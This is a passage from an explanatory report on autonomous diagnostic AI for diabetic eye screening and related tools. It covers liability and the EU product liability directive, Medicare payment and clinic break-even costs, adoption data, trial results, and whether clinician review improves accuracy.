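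Stricter regulation could therefore leave patients with fewer rights. If the FDA required premarket approval for autonomous software, it would get better evidence before sale, but a patient whose disease the software missed would probably lose most of her claims against its maker to preemption. Preemption doesn't protect the doctor or the clinic, so they would be the only defendants left, even though they may have done nothing wrong.

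### Digital Diagnostics' promise

Digital Diagnostics says that it takes responsibility for its software's diagnoses. In the company's *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, Abràmoff says it has been "advocating for and practicing" developer liability for years. The *Research Handbook* reports that the company carries medical malpractice insurance for IDx-DR and assumes liability for injuries arising from the system. Imaging Technology News also reported that the company, then called IDx, had bought insurance to cover patient injuries.

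He argues that a primary care doctor who uses the software outsources the decision about the patient's eyes. He told the AMA that doctors are rightly liable for their own medical decisions, but that this one belongs to the AI's creator. Slides from one of his lectures, published by the Californian telehealth center CalTRC (2024), likewise assign liability to the clinician when AI assists and to the creator when AI decides.

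The company's public statements don't give a cap on what it would pay, the size of its insurance or a list of exclusions, but the wording suggests some limits. Abràmoff speaks of liability for "the system output", and sponsored content in MedTech Dive refers to the accuracy of the screening results. The promise probably doesn't cover a clinic's own mistakes, such as losing a referral letter. It probably doesn't cover off-label use either, such as testing a patient who already has a diagnosis of retinopathy or using a camera that the label doesn't name, because the company validated its accuracy figures only for the labeled use.

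Saenz and colleagues don't describe the company's promise, even though the company's founder is a coauthor. They do say that AI makers can reduce their exposure by buying insurance, capping their total liability to a hospital, or getting the hospital to agree to cover the cost of harm that is the hospital's fault. These terms are common in commercial contracts, and a company could accept liability in principle while using all of them.

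The promise also doesn't guarantee compensation for the patient. Hanhart and colleagues describe it as contractual, so it settles who pays between the company and the clinics that buy the software. The woman in the example would still have to sue and prove her case. Her doctor would benefit more, since the company should pay if she won because of a misreading.

According to Hanhart and colleagues, no other maker has such an arrangement, which they call "innovative but exceptional." They write that most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with physicians, who become "liability sinks" for decisions they barely control. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines AI as autonomous only if its creator assumes medical liability. By that standard, most of the software in this field isn't autonomous, although it gives results with no clinician involved. The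 FDA defines the device by what it does, and its special controls don't require the maker to accept liability or carry insurance.

### What doctors and hospitals want

The American Medical Association has asked for developer liability since 2019. Tyroch (2026) reprints its policy in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution for one of the association's sections. The policy says that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and to prevent harm. For autonomous systems that screen, diagnose or treat, the association says that this is the developer, who "must accept this liability" for system failures and misdiagnoses. The association also says that developers should carry suitable insurance and state in their agreements with users that they accept this liability.

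The policy also says that a hospital or insurer should take the liability if it requires doctors to use an AI system and so prevents them from reducing the risk. It adds that a company that uses a nondisclosure agreement to hide flaws or injuries should be liable for any harm, and that doctors who have no reason to know of a problem with the software shouldn't be liable for its performance.

None of this binds a court, and the association has recently pushed for laws that would. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which settle who pays for claims. The association argues that physicians shouldn't have to serve as the safeguard against AI harming patients when so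 much of its development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026). In November, according to Bettelheim, it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

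The association represents doctors, who would benefit from a liability shield. But the shield could hurt patients if lawmakers passed it without the insurance requirement. The woman in the example would then have a claim only against the software company and perhaps the clinic, and a small company might not have the money to pay.

Doctors already have some duties to check AI for themselves. Federal health officials finalized a rule that requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms, according to the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but strongly opposed new liability for physicians. A family doctor has little chance of finding out whether eye software works worse for one ethnic group, because the makers' own trials were too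 small to show it.

Provider groups made similar arguments to the FDA in October 2026, in response to its discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. They asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on October 19, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026), and the AMA asked for risk-based oversight. Bettelheim writes that hospitals generally also want developers to monitor performance, because hospitals find it hard to spot flaws inside a "black box".

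The submissions concern generative AI, whereas the eye devices give one of a few fixed results. The FDA also can't decide who pays damages, but it can require a company to test and monitor its software. A company that ignored that requirement would be easier to sue.

### The makers' answer

Device makers mostly argue against extra regulation, not against liability itself. Their trade group, AdvaMed, told the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring duties that aren't based on a product's actual risk, according to Bettelheim. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access, discourage investment or let other countries take the lead in medical AI. The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according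 to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Makers have a good argument against bearing all the liability. They don't choose the patients, take the photographs or make sure patients see the specialist. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that the companies that design, train and deploy AI bear responsibility for what it does. But he also said "different parties are responsible for different cases". A company that had to pay for every bad outcome would be paying for the clinic's carelessness as well as its own, and would charge more to cover it.

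The *Research Handbook* uses an imaginary example to show why the total number of injuries matters as well as each party's share. Doctors, hospitals and developers share liability equally for 150 injuries, so each pays for 50. If AI cuts injuries by 60%, to 60, and the hospital takes over the doctors' share, the hospital pays for 40 and is better off despite its larger share. If AI cuts injuries by only 40%, to 90, the hospital pays for 60 and has a reason to reject software that would have prevented 60 injuries. The same arithmetic applies to a maker that accepts liability. It can afford to do so if its software makes few harmful errors, but a moderately good product could become unprofitable even though patients would be better off with it.

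### What malpractice insurance covers

Doctors may be sued whether or not they were at fault. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, predicts in Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026) that "somewhere in that loop is a human physician, and that physician will be sued". Plaintiffs' lawyers know how to sue doctors and hospitals. Suing an AI developer could take years, and a win would set a precedent in only one jurisdiction. Anderson compares AI with electronic health records, whose makers have faced very little litigation over them.

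An ordinary malpractice policy covers claims that a doctor gave negligent care, and a claim over a missed diagnosis would usually take that form. The policy should pay for the doctor's defense even if the software made the error. Coverage is less clear if the patient sues the clinic for choosing bad software, or if the policy excludes AI or off-label use of devices. Insurers have said little in public about how they treat autonomous diagnosis, so a clinic needs to read its policy and ask its insurer.

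NSO advises buyers of AI tools to "take advantage of the buyer's market" by bargaining for indemnification, for the developer to carry adequate insurance, and for information that helps them monitor the tool. It also suggests they insist that disclaimers in the terms of use not apply to them.

The timing of insurance matters for a slow disease like retinopathy because many malpractice policies pay only if the patient makes the claim while the policy is in force. If the software misses a patient's disease in 2026 and she sues in 2030, the company's 2026 policy may not cover her claim. The company would need to have kept up its coverage or bought an extension.

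### Europe's new product liability law

European patients will soon find it easier to get compensation from software companies. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The 1985 directive left this unclear, and American courts are still debating it.

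The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive gives her several kinds of help:

- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent that kind of injury.
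- If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.
- When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the court must consider any failure to do so when it decides whether the product was defective.

A patient could argue that screening software is like a smoke alarm because it is meant to prevent harm, such as blindness or death from cancer. Not every miss would be a defect, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect a test that never fails. But a company that advertises an accuracy of 99.8% encourages people to expect few errors. The company might argue that a wrong result is only information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. This argument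 seems weak, since the patient's complaint is about the software that produced the result.

The time limits suit slow diseases fairly well. A patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A company can't exclude or limit its liability to the patient by contract, so a disclaimer in its agreement with a hospital wouldn't stop her from suing it.

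ChestLink, DERM and Vara's software were on sale before the new directive took effect, so the older directive covers the existing versions. A substantial update can bring a product under the new directive, which gives companies a second reason, besides the AI Act, to put off major improvements. The new directive doesn't apply in England, where the NHS uses DERM.

The directive makes no special rule for autonomous diagnosis. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* points out that EU law doesn't scale liability to the level of autonomy declared in a product's certification. In 2017 the European Parliament had suggested something similar: the more autonomous the system, the more responsibility for whoever oversees its training.

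The directive also doesn't help a patient who wants to sue the hospital for carelessness. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Governments and lawmakers couldn't agree on the proposal. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, and later did. A patient's claim against a hospital or doctor therefore still depends on the law of the country she lives in.

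### Does accepting liability show that the software is safe?

The *Research Handbook* suggests that a company can signal quality by accepting liability, because it knows more about its product than its customers do. A company with bad software would expect many claims and wouldn't accept liability. The theory is sound, but the signal works only if liability costs makers of bad software much more than it costs makers of good software.

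In a group of 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have more than mild retinopathy, software with IDx-DR's sensitivity would miss about 130 of those 1,000. Software with 75% sensitivity, the level the FDA trial had to rule out, would miss 250. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 20 missed patients loses sight because of the delay and that a successful claim costs $500,000.

| Harmed patients who win compensation | Cost per test if the software misses 13% of cases | Cost per test if it misses 25% |
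|---|---|---|
| All of them | $325 | $625 |
| One in 50 | $6.50 | $12.50 |

If every harmed patient won their claim, the worse software would cost its maker $300 more per test than the better software, so accepting liability would be strong evidence of quality. If only one in 50 won, the difference would be $6, and a company with poor software could also accept liability and add the cost to its price.

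The second row is probably closer to the truth, because a patient may never connect her loss of sight with an old test, and causation is hard to prove. The promise may also cost little because the software rarely harms anyone. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Insurers could help, since an insurer that expects many claims will charge more or refuse to cover the product. The *Research Handbook* describes them as possible "quasi-independent" judges of quality. But insurers estimate future claims largely from past ones, and there have been few, if any.

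The promise also has a commercial purpose. A family doctor who expected to be liable for the software's errors would want a specialist to check the photographs, leaving the clinic little reason to buy autonomous software. MedTech Dive's sponsored article also says that the software can take over less of the work if a physician has to confirm the result and take responsibility for it. In Digital Diagnostics (2023), Abràmoff presents liability as a way to widen access to good technology, and he may well be right. Removing the doctor's fear of a lawsuit gets more patients tested, which is a benefit even if it doesn't show that the software is accurate.

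The same promise would be better evidence of safety from a company whose software clears mammograms or skin lesions. A missed cancer is usually discovered within a few years, and a radiologist or dermatologist can then check the earlier image on file to see whether the tumor was visible. More harmed patients could prove their cases, so poor software would cost its maker far more than good software. To judge the promise for eye software, a clinic could ask Digital Diagnostics how many claims it has received and what its insurer charges per test.

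## Who pays for autonomous diagnosis, and how much is it used?

In the United States, a clinic that tests a patient's eyes with autonomous software bills the patient's insurer. In 2026 Medicare pays $46.76 when software interprets the eye photographs and $30.39 when a doctor interprets them remotely. Even so, few clinics use the software. In a large collection of American medical records, about 6 in 10,000 patients with diabetes had the autonomous test in 2023.

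### What insurers pay

Clinics bill for retinal photographs under different CPT codes, depending on who interprets them. Code 92229, which took effect in January 2021, is for photographs that software interprets at the point of care. Corcoran Consulting Group's *Ophthalmic Imaging CPT Codes and Payment Data* (2026) lists Medicare's national rates, each of which covers both eyes:

| Code | Who interprets the photographs | Medicare payment, 2026 |
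|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Clinical staff, remotely | $18.70 |
| 92228 | A doctor, remotely | $30.39 |
| 92229 | Software | $46.76 |
| 92250 | An eye doctor, in ordinary eye care | $37.08 |

Medicare normally bases a fee on the doctor's work and the costs of running a practice, such as staff and equipment. A 92229 test involves no doctor's work, and the usual formula for practice costs left out most of the cost of the software. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, so let its regional contractors set the price in 2021. According to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening*, CMS had rejected the values that an AMA committee recommended, and the contractors were setting lower rates. For 2022, CMS set a national price using the value of another eye-care code that involves no doctor's work. Digital Diagnostics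 welcomed this as a sign that CMS understands how hard innovation is.

The fee has barely risen since. It was $45.75 in 2023, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. It will probably fall in 2027. Medicare sets each fee by multiplying the service's relative value by a conversion factor, and *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that this factor will drop from about $33.40 to $32.63 for most doctors. If the relative value of 92229 stays the same, its fee will be about $45.68. Most of the cut comes from the end of a temporary 2.5% raise (KFF, *Medicare Physician Payments*, 2026), so Congress could still reverse it.

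Private insurers tend to pay more than Medicare, while Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, often pays less. PayerPrice, a website that compares insurers' rates, lists averages of about $52 to $102 for four private insurers and a median of $36.99 for eight state Medicaid programs. Federally funded community health centers usually get a flat payment per visit, so they receive no separate fee for the test. These centers are among the places where the test could do the most good, because many of their patients have trouble getting to an eye doctor.

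Another advantage of code 92229 over the codes for remote reading is that a clinic may be able to bill it on the same day as an ordinary office visit. Corcoran Consulting Group says clinics generally can't do this with a remote reading, but its partial list of services that conflict with 92229 doesn't include office visits. Clinics have found the rules confusing. In May 2026, CPT Assistant's *Coding Clarification* (2026) went over the retinal codes again because of "ongoing questions" about them.

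Autonomous software can also reduce the income of doctors who used to read the images. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) points out that this loss is small if eye software mainly reaches people who would otherwise go unscreened. It adds that Danish hospital doctors are salaried, so a radiologist there doesn't lose a fee when software reports a normal chest X-ray.

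### Credit for completed exams

American clinics can also earn money by raising the share of their patients with diabetes who get an eye exam. Health insurers report this share under HEDIS, a widely used set of quality measures. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the organization in charge of HEDIS changed the wording so that an exam by autonomous AI counts. Medicare has a similar measure, number 117 in its Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), which adjusts doctors' pay based on their scores. The measure covers patients with diabetes aged 18 to 75 who had a visit during the year, according to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS Quality Measure 117*. Pennic (2026) reports in *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule to Accelerate Value-Based Prevention* that CMS plans to end the traditional version of MIPS by 2031.

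AEYE Health uses both measures to sell its software. It also tells clinics to expect about $45 to $55 per autonomous test, compared with $17 to $18 for remote reading and nothing for referring the patient elsewhere. These figures are revenue before the clinic pays for the software.

The measures count exams, so a clinic gets credit for testing a patient even if the software flags a problem and the patient never sees a specialist.

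### When does a clinic break even?

A clinic's profit or loss depends mostly on how many patients it tests:

Tests needed per year = yearly cost of the camera ÷ (fee per test − running cost per test)

The costs in this example are assumptions. Suppose a tabletop camera costs $20,000 and lasts five years, or $4,000 a year. The software company charges $25 per test, and a medical assistant who costs the clinic $30 an hour spends 10 minutes on each patient. Each test then costs $30 to run, which at the Medicare rate leaves the clinic $16.76 to put toward the camera. The last column is for a handheld camera with an assumed price of $8,000 and the same five-year life.

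| Payer | Fee | Tests needed per year, tabletop camera | Tests needed per year, handheld camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid, median of eight states | $36.99 | 573 | 229 |
| Medicare, 2027 (estimated) | $45.68 | 256 | 103 |
| Medicare, 2026 | $46.76 | 239 | 96 |
| Lowest of the four private insurers | $51.74 | 184 | 74 |
| Highest of the four private insurers | $101.56 | 56 | 23 |

A family doctor with 2,000 patients would have about 210 with diagnosed diabetes if the practice matched the national rate of 10.5%. Some can't take the test because they already have a retinopathy diagnosis, and others already see an eye doctor. At the Medicare rate, the doctor would lose money on the tabletop camera even after testing all 210, but would break even on the handheld camera after testing just under half. Five such doctors sharing a tabletop camera would need to test less than a quarter of their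 patients with diabetes to break even.

A bonus for completed exams could change the number of tests a clinic needs more than the choice of camera does. If an insurer paid an extra $25 per completed exam, a clinic with the tabletop camera would need 96 Medicare tests a year instead of 239.

### How much do clinics use the software?

*Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2023, was the first national count of AI billing. It found more than 10,000 insurance claims each for only two kinds of AI: software that assesses coronary artery disease and software that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy.

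Manatt, a professional services firm, then used Medicare claims to count the patients who received any service with an AI billing code. The number rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023. Heart software accounted for much of this growth. The second most used AI service, which analyzes electrocardiograms, reached almost 40,000 Medicare patients, so the eye test must have reached fewer than that between 2021 and 2023.

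*Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) summarizes the most detailed figures on the eye test, which come from a study by Shah, Sokol and colleagues. They searched the records of nearly 5 million patients with diabetes at 62 American healthcare organizations. Clinics used code 92229 about 58 times per 100,000 of these patients in 2021 and 58.6 times in 2023, almost no change despite the new national price. Over the three years, the software tested 3,440 people, or 2.2% of the patients who had any of the eye-imaging services in the study and 0.09% of all the patients with diabetes.

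In August 2026, Dvey-Aharon and colleagues wrote that the first two devices, IDx-DR and EyeArt, account for less than 0.1% of all US screenings. This estimate, which comes from a competitor, is based on the study by Shah and colleagues, but the 0.09% in that study is a share of patients, not screenings. Many patients have no exam in a given year, so the share of screenings must be higher. The 2023 rate works out to about 0.12% of screenings if half of patients are examined each year, and about 0.4% if only 15% are. The competitor's figure is therefore somewhat too low for 2023, and it was almost three years out of date when the paper appeared.

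Use may have grown a lot since 2023. Hanhart and colleagues cite a report by Digital Diagnostics that its software is in more than 1,000 clinics. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, written by company employees, describes four health centers that together performed 174 exams a month, or about 520 a year each. At that rate, a thousand clinics would test more than 500,000 people a year. But the 2023 rate, applied to the roughly 40 million Americans with diabetes, gives only about 23,000 tests a year for all makers combined. Either use has grown enormously since 2023, or many of those clinics rarely use the software.

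Billing records also miss some tests, particularly at clinics that get a flat payment per visit. According to Serif Health's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Medical Devices*, much clinical use of AI is not separately billable. The true number of eye tests could therefore be higher than the number in the claims, but nobody has published a count of the unbilled ones.

### Who gets tested, and where?

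In the study by Shah and colleagues, more than 80% of the patients who had the AI test lived in the South, compared with about 40% of those who had other kinds of eye imaging. Almost half of the AI-tested patients were Black, compared with about a quarter of the others. This suggests that the software reached people who often miss out on eye care.

*Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices* seems to show the opposite. It found that medical AI was much more common in areas that were metropolitan, had higher incomes, or had academic medical centers. But that finding covers all medical AI, including the heart software, and it describes neighborhoods rather than patients. A university hospital in a rich district may treat many poor people. The study by Shah and colleagues also included only 3,440 patients for whom AI was used, so a few busy Southern hospitals could account for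 most of the regional pattern.

Nagy, Westlund and colleagues (2025) plan to use records from 2021 to 2024 to compare adults with type 2 diabetes who had an office exam, a remote reading or an AI test. They have published a protocol but no results yet.

The cameras are usually in primary care or diabetes clinics. One of the four health centers in *Determinants for scalable adoption* put them in its laboratory, where patients with diabetes already go for blood tests. KFF Health News describes a group of clinics that did about 700 exams in a year and referred nearly a quarter of the patients to a specialist. At the Medicare rate and the costs assumed above, 700 exams would pay for two tabletop cameras but not quite three.

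### Why do so few clinics use it?

Payment alone doesn't guarantee that an AI tool will spread. In 2001 Medicare began paying for older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and its use grew quickly. Clinics could charge an added fee for using it on scans they were already taking and radiologists were already reading. A family practice, however, must buy a camera, train someone to use it and find time for a new test before it can use eye software.

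But remote reading by humans has the same requirements and pays less per test, and its use grew by 185% between 2021 and 2023 while use of the AI test stayed flat. Cameras, staff time and low fees may explain why many clinics offer no eye test, but not why so many of the clinics that started offering one chose human readers. They probably did so partly because of the price of the software, worries about liability and the difficulty of getting a good enough photograph while the patient waits.

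Photographs from primary care are often poor. Researchers at Temple University in Philadelphia compared screening photographs from nine primary care settings with those from two eye clinics and found that the primary care photographs were three times as likely to be unusable, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*. A remote reader may be able to use an imperfect photograph, but autonomous software rejects it. The clinic then has to retake it, use eye drops (which about a quarter of patients needed in IDx-DR's 2017 trial) or refer the patient elsewhere.

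Retakes and drops take up staff time. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who have a competing system, write that an IDx-DR exam can take up to 30 minutes, while theirs takes one or two. They are comparing a slow case with a typical one, but a slow exam is certainly expensive. In the break-even example, raising the assistant's time from 10 minutes to 30 would raise the number of Medicare tests needed from 239 a year to 592.

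The health centers in *Determinants for scalable adoption* also had to find eligible patients. Two used central teams or diabetes nurses to search the records and phone these patients in advance, while another had staff check the day's appointments each morning. Two centers began without a "clinical champion", a senior clinician who promotes the test, and did few exams. After each found one, monthly exams rose from 8 to 95 at one center and from 16 to 79 at the other. With the costs assumed above, a center doing 8 Medicare exams a month would lose about $2,400 a year, and one doing 95 would make about $15,000.

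The company's employees present this as sustainable growth, but the figures leave some doubt. The 95 and the 79 add up to 174, the total for all four centers at the end of the year. Unless exams at those two centers had fallen back by then, the other two were doing almost none.

Tabletop cameras are expensive, bulky and hard to move between rooms. A clinic that already owns a camera may have to buy another, because the FDA clears each product only for particular camera models. The researchers in Hutton's article list this among the obstacles, along with cost and lack of awareness.

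They also mention that the software is hard to fit into existing systems. If it isn't connected to the clinic's electronic records, staff have to order the test and enter the result separately. AEYE Health has been connecting its software to Epic, a widely used record system, so that doctors can order an exam and see the result there. Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR* repeats the company's claim that the exam then takes under a minute.

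A clinic that finds disease also needs somewhere to send the patient. Three of the four health centers had no eye specialists of their own and had to arrange referrals before they could start. At least one employed a coordinator to make sure patients got to the specialist. Patients often don't go. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* cites studies in which only 5 to 30% of patients with a positive result from remote screening saw a specialist. The test fee includes nothing extra for this follow-up work, so a clinic that does it well earns less than the break-even example suggests.

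### ACCESS: do more young people complete the exam?

The ACCESS trial tested whether more young people complete an eye exam when a diabetes clinic does it with software than when they get a referral. Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly split 164 people aged 8 to 21 into two groups. The first group of 81 took the IDx-DR test at the clinic. The other 83 got a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted explanation of why the exam matters.

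All 81 people in the software group completed an exam. In the referral group, 18 of the 82 people whom the researchers could analyze (22%) did so within six months. The study design almost guaranteed the software group's result, because its members only had to stay for a test at a clinic they were already visiting. That convenience is also the software's main benefit, so the comparison is fair, but a 100% completion rate is unlikely in ordinary practice.

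The trial provides less evidence about who reached a specialist. In the software group, 16 of 81 people saw an eye care provider, all after a positive result, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group. The software didn't increase the number of visits, but it should have made them more useful, because none of the 18 people who went after an ordinary referral had diabetic eye disease.

But many of the software's referrals were false alarms. Compared with a retina specialist's review of the same images, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. These figures imply that only about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease. If flagged patients with and without the disease were equally likely to attend a visit, about 6 of the 16 visits were by patients who had it.

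The FDA has not cleared IDx-DR for people this young. Young patients also rarely need drops, and the software gave a result for all of them, which won't happen with older adults. Some had already taken the test in an earlier study and may have been more willing to take it again. The researchers, who included Abràmoff, did not compare the software with remote reading and did not measure treatment or vision.

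Results from ordinary clinics are more modest. Stanford's STATUS program put IDx-DR in community clinics, and HCPLive reports that the share of patients with diabetes who had a yearly eye exam there rose from 65.2% to 72.8%. The increase may have had other causes, but it is probably a better guide than ACCESS to what a clinic with a fairly high exam rate should expect.

### Bangladesh: do specialists get through more patients?

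*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested the software at an eye clinic in Bangladesh with three specialists and more patients than they could see. The trial randomized whole days instead of individual patients. The 993 eligible patients with diabetes all took the software's test. On 51 of the 105 days, patients with a negative result got it from the software and didn't need to see a specialist. On the other 54 days, everyone saw a specialist regardless of the result. The specialists were not told which kind of day it was.

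| | Software's result used | Software's result not used |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist hours | 763 | 819 |
| Patients with diabetes who saw a specialist | 858 | 920 |
| Patients with diabetes who saw only the software | 331 | 0 |
| Completed visits per specialist hour, patients with diabetes | 1.59 | 1.14 |
| Completed visits per specialist hour, all patients | 4.05 | 3.36 |

Productivity among patients with diabetes rose by 40%. In the raw counts, specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes per hour in person on both kinds of day, so the whole gain came from the 331 people who went home after the software's test. The gain is still real because those people would otherwise have taken up the specialists' time. The specialists saw other patients instead and spent more of the day on complicated cases.

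The software had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 84% when measured against human graders. At those rates, it probably missed disease in about 6 of the 331 patients.

The result applies to clinics with a permanent queue. At a clinic that works by appointment, the specialists would gain nothing until someone booked extra patients into the free slots. The result also doesn't show that an American family practice would become more productive, since the software adds a task there and saves time mainly for eye doctors elsewhere.

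Abramoff and colleagues found that the clinic scheduled 0.61 treatments per day when it used the software's results and 0.70 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing more patients did not lead to noticeably more treatment, although the trial was too small to detect a moderate change. The researchers did not measure vision.

### Does it save anyone's sight?

No published trial appears to have tested whether autonomous screening prevents vision loss. The indirect evidence is good. Nagy and colleagues cite research finding that timely treatment cuts the risk of blindness by over 90%, but screening helps only the patients who go on to get treated.

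Testing directly whether the software prevents vision loss would be expensive. If 2% of patients with diabetes would suffer serious vision loss over three years under ordinary care, and the software would cut this to 1.5%, a trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The ACCESS trial had 164 patients in total and followed them for six months.

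Evidence on patient outcomes is also scarce for other medical AI. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device the FDA had authorized up to December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered clinical trial, and 28 of those trials mainly measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Three of the trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

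The number of devices with such evidence is probably somewhat higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, which usually wouldn't link to a study that began after the device was authorized, as ACCESS did. They also searched the medical literature, but for terms such as "mortality" and "readmission", which might not appear in a paper about an eyesight trial. Even if they missed several trials for each one they found, more than 95% of the devices would have no such evidence.

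Abulibdeh and colleagues blame this partly on insurers, who pay for authorized devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit. Under code 92229, for example, Medicare pays the same $46.76 for any cleared eye device, so a maker's customers would not receive a higher fee if it spent years on a trial measuring patients' vision.

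## Does a clinician's check make the result safer?

A rule requiring clinicians to review every result assumes that they will catch the software's errors and add few new ones. Five radiology societies describe this assumption in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), but warn that recent studies cast doubt on it.

A clinician's check makes the result safer only if the clinician makes different mistakes from the software, because a reviewer who overlooks the same tumors adds nothing. The clinician also needs time to look at each image properly and has to stay alert through long runs of correct results. Based on PRAIM's figures, a radiologist who could see the software's "normal" tags would spend about 84 hours reading scans with that tag for each cancer found among them. When the clinician and the software disagree, the clinician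 also has to judge which is right.

### How a reviewer can raise or lower accuracy

Take the earlier example of software that tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. This table adds three imaginary reviewers, each of whom sees every image and can change any result:

| Who makes the final decision | Missed disease | Needless referrals | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 13 | 81 | 94 |
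| A careful reviewer | 8 | 47 | 55 |
| A reviewer who accepts almost everything | 13 | 80 | 93 |
| A reviewer who acts only on obvious disease | 37 | 12 | 49 |

The careful reviewer finds 8 of the 13 missed patients and cancels 50 needless referrals, but also clears 3 sick patients and refers 16 more healthy ones. The last reviewer makes the fewest errors but sends home nearly three times as many sick patients as the software does alone. The ophthalmologists studied by Lim and colleagues were a little like this last reviewer. They rarely raised a false alarm but found only 28% of the diseased eyes.

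Review reduces total errors only if the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce. A reviewer who wrongly changes 3% of the software's 906 correct results introduces 27 errors, and so has to correct 29% of the software's 94 errors to break even. Breaking even is harder when the software is more accurate. If it made only 30 errors in 1,000 results, the same reviewer would have to correct 97% of them.

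A hospital can avoid part of this problem by letting the reviewer change an all-clear to a referral but not the reverse, as in DERM's second read. The reviewer then can't dismiss any disease the software found, but the hospital will get more needless referrals.

### Who corrects whom in mammography?

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) measured how often reviewers fix wrong results and how often they change right ones to wrong. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or a commercial program, Breast-SlimView, read each case first and marked anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then read every case with the marks visible, and each made a final decision.

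The second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors but changed 68 of their 1,314 correct results to wrong ones. Most of the improvement was in false alarms, which fell from 394 to 256. Missed cancers fell only from 52 to 45, because the second readers found 20 of the missed cancers but dismissed 13 others that the first readers had marked. The software appears to have found all 13.

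| Who read the mammogram | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 83.6% | 71.5% |
| One radiologist alone | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Software, then a radiologist | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Two radiologists in turn | 90.7% | 83.6% |

A radiologist's check therefore improved on the software alone, mainly by removing false alarms. It did much less to catch missed cancers, which are the main danger when software clears scans. The radiologists were also more skeptical of the software than of each other, and were about twice as likely to correct a first reader's error if it came from the software rather than another radiologist.

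Breast-SlimView is a real product, so these results are more relevant to autonomous mammography than most. But it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the healthy breasts, and cancer was much more common among the women than in ordinary screening. Readers who see cancer that often probably look harder than they normally would.

Software and radiologists make somewhat different mistakes. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) compared the breast cancers that each had missed. Masses made up about 41% of the missed lesions in both groups, but calcifications were more common among those the humans missed (27%, compared with 18% for the software). Reviewers also rated more of the human misses as very visible in retrospect (26%, compared with 17% for the software). A second look can catch a very visible cancer that was overlooked, but it helps less when the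 tumor is barely visible to anyone.

### Automation bias

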